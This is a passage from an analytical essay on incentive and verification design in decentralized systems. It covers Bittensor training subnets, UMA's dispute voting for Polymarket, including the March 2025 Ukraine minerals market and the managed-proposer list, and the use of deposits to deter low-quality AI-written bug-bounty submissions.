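| WinoGrande (common sense) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 63.3 |

The data-centre models are far behind today's best, so the result shows only that paid strangers can train a usable model. It is still stronger evidence of useful work than agreement between validators, because the model would have been poor if most of the selected updates had been worthless. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of the payment rule, since the models also differ in their data and training methods.

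On average, 24.4 miners submitted updates in each round and the validator selected 16.9. The other 7.5 included suspected copiers, but miners can also be left out because of faults, low-quality work or the limit of 20 updates per round, so this isn't a rate of cheating. At least 70 registered identities contributed over the run. Lidin and colleagues call this a minimum for the number of participants, because identities can change hands. But one owner can also hold several identities, so the number of independent participants could be lower. Each miner needed at least eight high-end B200 processors, which makes extra accounts expensive but also excludes most people from a network that is formally open to everyone.

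### When only the best model earns

Miners on Bittensor's Subnet 9 originally trained complete models separately, and the best model won the reward. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, report that the subnet produced models with up to 14 billion parameters, but that "winner-takes-all" rewards encouraged miners to hoard their models. A miner that shared a good model early would have helped its rivals win. Quinque and colleagues don't measure the hoarding. They work for Macrocosmos, which helped build the original subnet, so they were criticising their own company's work, but they were also presenting its replacement.

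In IOTA, the replacement, miners each train some layers of one shared model and earn a fixed amount for each piece of work they process. Validators pick miners at random, re-run part of their work and compare the results. Miners don't know when a validator is watching, so they can't behave well only during checks. However, they must follow the prescribed procedure exactly, so they can't invent better training methods. Gauntlet leaves them that freedom because it measures what an update achieves, regardless of how the miner produced it.

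Gauntlet's squared payout is a compromise between proportional pay and winner-takes-all. An exponent above two would make splitting accounts less attractive, but it would also increase the top miner's share and the incentive to keep useful methods secret.

IOTA also gives each section of the model to two miners to combine, so that each can expose the other's errors. Quinque and colleagues argue that this prevents collusion, because miners don't know who else has their sections. But an owner with several accounts can compare their assignments. If one owner controls 10 of 50 miners, it holds both copies of 45 of the 1,225 sections, about 4%, and can corrupt those without causing any disagreement. The paper's evidence comes from simulations and early trials, because it was published before the planned June 2025 launch on Bittensor's main network.

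### A vote on whether Ukraine had agreed to a deal

Gauntlet measures loss, which doesn't depend on opinion. Polymarket often has no such measure, because its users bet on events described in ordinary language. It relies on UMA, a network whose token holders settle disputes about what happened.

Someone first posts an answer and a deposit. If nobody objects within a set period, the answer stands. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, a 2026 paper on automated settlement, reports that this period lasts between two hours and two days and that users dispute only about 1.5% of answers. Disputes go to a sealed vote. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), each holder's voting power depends on how many tokens they hold. Voters earn rewards for siding with the majority, and a P + epsilon bribe exploits this kind of rule.

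In March 2025, a Polymarket contract drew about $7 million in bets on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with US President Donald Trump before April. *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (Malwa, 2025) reports that the price of "yes" implied a probability of 9% on 24 March and 100% a day later, although the two countries had not announced an agreement. The market settled as "yes". The two countries later reached a deal, which Nixey (2025) discussed on 6 May in *Zelenskyy and Trump have agreed a minerals deal*.

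Suspicion fell on a voter called BornTooLate.eth. Cryptonewz (2025), reproducing a news report, put that voter's holding at about 1.3 million UMA tokens, among the five largest stakes in the system. UMA's supporters denied that this was an attack. Polymarket admitted that the market had settled too soon. It also admitted that the market had settled "against the expectations of our users", in a statement quoted by Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. But it denied that this was a market failure and refused refunds.

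The known holdings don't support the claim that one voter decided the result alone. UMA's *Fact vs. Fiction* (2025), a general defence of the system published that September, reports that about 23 million tokens take part in each vote and that an answer needs 65% of them, or about 15 million. At that turnout, 1.3 million tokens make up 6% of the vote. A community handbook, Polymarket Guide's *Community Reaction*, later credited BornTooLate with three wallets of about 2 million tokens each, but even those would make up only 26% of the vote. If turnout and the threshold were similar in March, many other holders must also have voted "yes". They may have believed that the deal was practically done, or expected others to vote that way. *Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* (2025) cites the case to illustrate the worry that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth when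 large holders visibly back the wrong answer.

The three wallets also show a weakness in UMA's figure for the largest active voter's stake, 2.07 million tokens, which counts each address as a separate voter. *Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* reports that five wallets held 45.6% of the votes and 13 held more than 65%, enough to decide any question. Those 13 wallets could belong to fewer than 13 owners.

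### What a wrong vote costs

UMA takes 0.1% of a voter's stake for each wrong vote. By its own figures, a holder of 2 million tokens would lose about $2,800, which implies a price of about $1.40 per token. A holder of 1.3 million would lose about $1,800. Someone who bought $200 of "yes" shares at 9 cents each would make slightly more than this $1,800 if the answer was "yes". If a false answer wins the vote, its supporters lose nothing, because the system takes stake from the honest minority instead.

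UMA's main argument is that a corrupt result would destroy the value of the attacker's own tokens. This is a much larger threat, since 1.3 million tokens were worth about $1.8 million and a false vote that lowered the price by even 6% would lose their holder more than $100,000. But the token was still worth about $1.40 almost six months after the Ukraine vote, so one widely criticised decision did not make it worthless. UMA would not accept that the vote was corrupt, so the case doesn't fully test its argument.

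Some voters also bet on the questions they decide. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, reports a *Wall Street Journal* analysis that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had bet on the outcome. The analysis doesn't show that these voters went against the evidence to favor their bets. The true share could be higher, because a voter can bet from an account that nobody has linked to the voting wallet.

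Sealed voting still let voters choose which of their votes to open. In a later dispute about whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit, BornTooLate voted from all three wallets but opened only one vote. According to the Polymarket Guide, people speculated that the wallets had voted differently and that the owner had opened whichever vote matched the emerging majority. Nobody can confirm this from the two votes that stayed sealed. Bittensor found the same loophole in its early sealed scores.

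Language models provide a rough outside check on the rulings. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave five models 259 disputed questions that UMA had settled. The best model agreed with UMA in 89.6% of cases. That suggests most rulings follow the public evidence, but it doesn't show who was right in the rest. They told the models to search only for information from before each ruling. If a model still found later news of the result, its agreement with UMA would be inflated.

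### Restricting who may answer first

After the dispute, Polymarket asked users for ideas and promised clearer rules. The largest change since then limits who may post the first answer. In *UMIP-189*, Poettcker (2025) proposed a version of UMA's contract that Polymarket could manage, and in August UMA introduced a list of approved proposers. According to UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025), the change is meant to reduce poor and premature answers. Disputes still go to UMA's token holders.

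UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that incorrect answers fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month. A developer quoted in the Polymarket Guide said the approved addresses had posted 96% of all answers over the previous three months. If nothing else changed, the excluded addresses had posted 4% of the answers but about 59% of the errors, which makes their error rate roughly 35 times that of the approved addresses. But this is only a before-and-after comparison, so part of the fall could have come from easier questions.

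UMA's entry requirement is modest. According to its documentation, an account needs at least five answers in six months and an accuracy above 95%, so a newcomer with five answers must get them all right. An account that is right 90% of the time has a 59% chance of doing so. Its owner could improve those odds by choosing easy questions or trying several accounts, although each answer requires a deposit. Critics quoted in the Polymarket Guide object that most approved addresses are bots, and that the problem lies in checking answers, not posting them.

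Checking may have become less rewarding as answers improved. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) examined one group of Polymarket questions and counted 27,378 first answers in November 2025. One address posted 45% of them, and five posted 71%. Of the 27,102 answers that the study could compare with the final result, about 28 differed from it. Someone who checked answers at random would have found about one such error per 968 checks. Even if every successful challenger received a $750 deposit, the amount that Malwa reports, a check would have earned about 77 cents on average. Polymarket traders who stand to lose money also have their own reason to object to a wrong answer, whereas a requester who buys a patch may have nobody else with a reason to check it.

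The new list also did not settle who should interpret ambiguous questions. In June 2026, a $345 million market depended on whether an interim agreement between the United States and Iran met a requirement for a "permanent" end to hostilities. Dina (2026) reports in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that nine token holders controlled half of the voting power. An OpenZeppelin audit describes a contract that connects the second version of Polymarket's system to UMA and adds an option to pause a question before anyone answers it.

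### Bounties that anyone can enter

An open bounty has the opposite problem from a system where answers are rarely disputed, because someone has to check every submission. The curl project, which maintains a widely used free program for transferring data, paid for reports of security flaws. AI-written reports overwhelmed the people checking them, and the project ended its bounty in early 2026.

In the patch example, anyone may submit a patch for the 100-token reward, and the requester pays 5 tokens for each check. If half of the submissions are genuine, the requester spends 10 tokens on checks for each genuine patch. That rises to 100 tokens, as much as the reward itself, if one in 20 is genuine, and to 500 if one in 100 is. The senders of fakes pay none of this cost. If even 1% of their fakes pass the check, each fake earns them 1 token on average, so they have a reason to keep sending more.

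A refundable deposit would change this calculation. Suppose the requester returns the deposit when it accepts a patch and keeps it otherwise. If a submission has probability *e* of passing, sending a worthless one loses money on average when the deposit is larger than

100*e*/(1 − *e*).

A deposit of just over 1 token is enough when fakes pass 1% of the time. Deposits that replace checks have to be far larger, but here the verifier checks every submission, so the deposit only has to make it unprofitable to submit poor work in bulk.

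A deposit of 5 tokens would also cover the cost of rejecting a patch. If one submission in 20 is genuine, the 19 lost deposits bring in 95 tokens, and the requester's net checking cost per genuine patch falls from 100 tokens to 5. An honest contributor who faces a 10% risk of wrongful rejection would lose half a token on average. However, an operator who submits unchecked AI output that is right one time in 20 would still make a small profit unless the deposit were more than 5.26 tokens.

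A requester that keeps lost deposits gains from rejecting good patches, and so does a verifier that earns more for a rejection than for an approval. Paying the verifier the same fee for either verdict and destroying any surplus would avoid this. Deposits also don't create more experts, so a small team could still receive more reports than it has time to read. They could also discourage a stranger who has found a real flaw but isn't sure of it. Losing one report of a security bug could do far more harm than many wasted checks.

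UMA's experience suggests that deposits won't always be enough, since it required a $750 deposit for an answer and still chose to exclude proposers without a good record. But a proposer on UMA loses the deposit for a poor answer only if someone disputes it, whereas a bounty's verifier examines every submission. Ending the payments, as curl did, removes the profit from fake reports without requiring a deposit, but it also removes the reward for finding real flaws.

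### Errors that nobody disputes

Polymarket's first answers have a near-perfect record partly because an error that nobody notices becomes the final result and counts as correct. Similarly, a copied update that passed Gauntlet's checks would appear in the records as an honest contribution.

Random audits could put an upper bound on the rate of such errors, as Thaman's review of unflagged runs did. If independent reviewers found no mistakes in 3,000 undisputed answers, about a ninth of those counted in November 2025, the true error rate would be below about 0.1%. The reviewers would have to judge each question without relying on the recorded result, and ambiguous questions would still have no agreed answer to check that result against.

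Audits can't show what honest participants would have done under different rules. The records contain no answers from accurate newcomers whom UMA's list excluded, no updates from miners who would have joined Subnet 3 under proportional pay, and no flaws that researchers might have reported to curl for money. Polymarket decides market by market whether to use UMA's list, so it could use the list for a random half of new markets and compare the results. A bounty's organiser could ask a random half of newcomers for a deposit and count the real flaws that each half reports, but anyone asked to pay could open another account to try to avoid the deposit.
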